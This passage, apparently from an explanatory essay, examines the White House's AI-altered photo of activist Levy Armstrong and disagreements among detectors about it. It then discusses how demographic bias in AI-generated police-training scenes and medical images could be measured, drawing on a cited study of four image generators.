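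A video her husband took supports the original version. It lasts over seven minutes, and she doesn't appear to cry at any point (Brook and Raza, 2026, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*). An agent who was also filming told her, "We don't want to create a false narrative." When reporters asked about the altered picture, the White House pointed them to a spokesman's post that called it a meme and promised more.

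The White House's picture was almost certainly false, but the software behind it is uncertain. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that Google's watermark detector first identified the picture as edited with Google's AI, but classified it as authentic in a later test. EFF cites a New York Times test in which another detector found signs of manipulation only in the White House's version. The Times also made nearly identical pictures by giving Noem's original to Gemini and to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told CBS News that AI editing was likely.

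Reports differ on whether the edit also darkened Levy Armstrong's skin. EFF says it did, while CBS News describes her expression as the only apparent difference. Neither gives a measurement. Someone could check by comparing the lightness of her face, her clothes and the background in the two files. If everything became darker, the cause could be a general change in brightness, but if only her skin did, the edit must have affected it specifically.

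EFF argues that the only reason to darken Levy Armstrong's skin would be to stir up racial prejudice. The evidence doesn't establish this, because AI editors can change skin tone without being asked, although those in Seo and colleagues' test usually lightened it. An accidental change could still reinforce a stereotype, but it would be a fault in the tool and not proof of the user's intent. Her race was neither requested nor a default, since she is a real person in a real photograph.

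Defenders of the post treat it as obvious humour. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, told the Associated Press that people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise it as a meme, but that grandparents might not, because it looks real (interview in Fortune's *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'*, 2026). His second point undermines the defence, particularly because potential jurors might see the picture. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that some people might read the woman's apparent fear as guilt. Another lawyer, Ron Kuby, did not expect a judge to impose a meaningful penalty.

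### Training scenes

Police academies, simulator companies, security courses and jury or bias training could all use generated scenes to produce more scenarios at low cost, but it is unclear how widely they do. None of the audits of image and video generators described so far tested such training material or tallied the demographics of the suspects in it, so there is no measured default to report.

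Training deserves a different test from news because trainees have to act on what they see and then learn whether they were right. Suppose a course has 100 scenes, each with one person who may be armed. Half of the people are Black and half are white, so the overall cast is balanced. If 30 of the 50 Black people carry a weapon but only 10 of the 50 white people do, then

P(armed | Black) = 30/50 = 60% and P(armed | white) = 10/50 = 20%.

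If Black people in a use-of-force drill are more likely to be armed than other people, a trainee would score better by treating Black people as more dangerous. The drill should make people of every race equally likely to be armed, so that trainees have to watch each person's hands. Checking this requires no crime statistics, and a set of scenes that matched arrest figures could fail. The same check should cover clothing and expression, since a course could also teach recruits to associate hoodies or scowls with guns.

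Medicine offers a limited comparison, because teachers already use AI-generated pictures of patients in slides and reading material. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) generated 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases for *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*. Two people rated each picture, and they agreed closely on race and ethnicity (kappa 0.896).

| Source | White patients |
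|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 87% |
| Midjourney | 78% |
| Microsoft's Bing Image Generator | 68% |
| Meta's Imagine | 28% |
| Real patients, pooled data | 20% |

Three of the four generators drew far too many white patients by this benchmark. The size of the gap depends partly on the country, since teachers in a mostly white one would expect more than 20% of patients to be white. Other errors don't depend on the country. Adobe's and Meta's generators, and to some extent Midjourney's, drew both men and women for diseases that affect only one sex, including prostate cancer. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that a diversity correction caused these errors, but they had no access to the companies' methods and call this speculation.

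Fifteen of the diseases carry a stigma, including HIV infection and substance use disorder. The team found no substantial over-representation of Black, Hispanic or Asian people in pictures of these diseases. This differs from Stable Diffusion's dark-skinned inmates and felons, and suggests that image generators don't always depict stigmatised people with darker skin. But the study used different generators, which could explain the difference instead.

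The comparison with police training only partly holds, because medical students need to learn which groups get sickle cell disease most often, but no race is correct for the armed person in a drill. A course designer could still have two people rate every picture, as the study did, but would also need to record the role of each person shown and whether that person was a threat.
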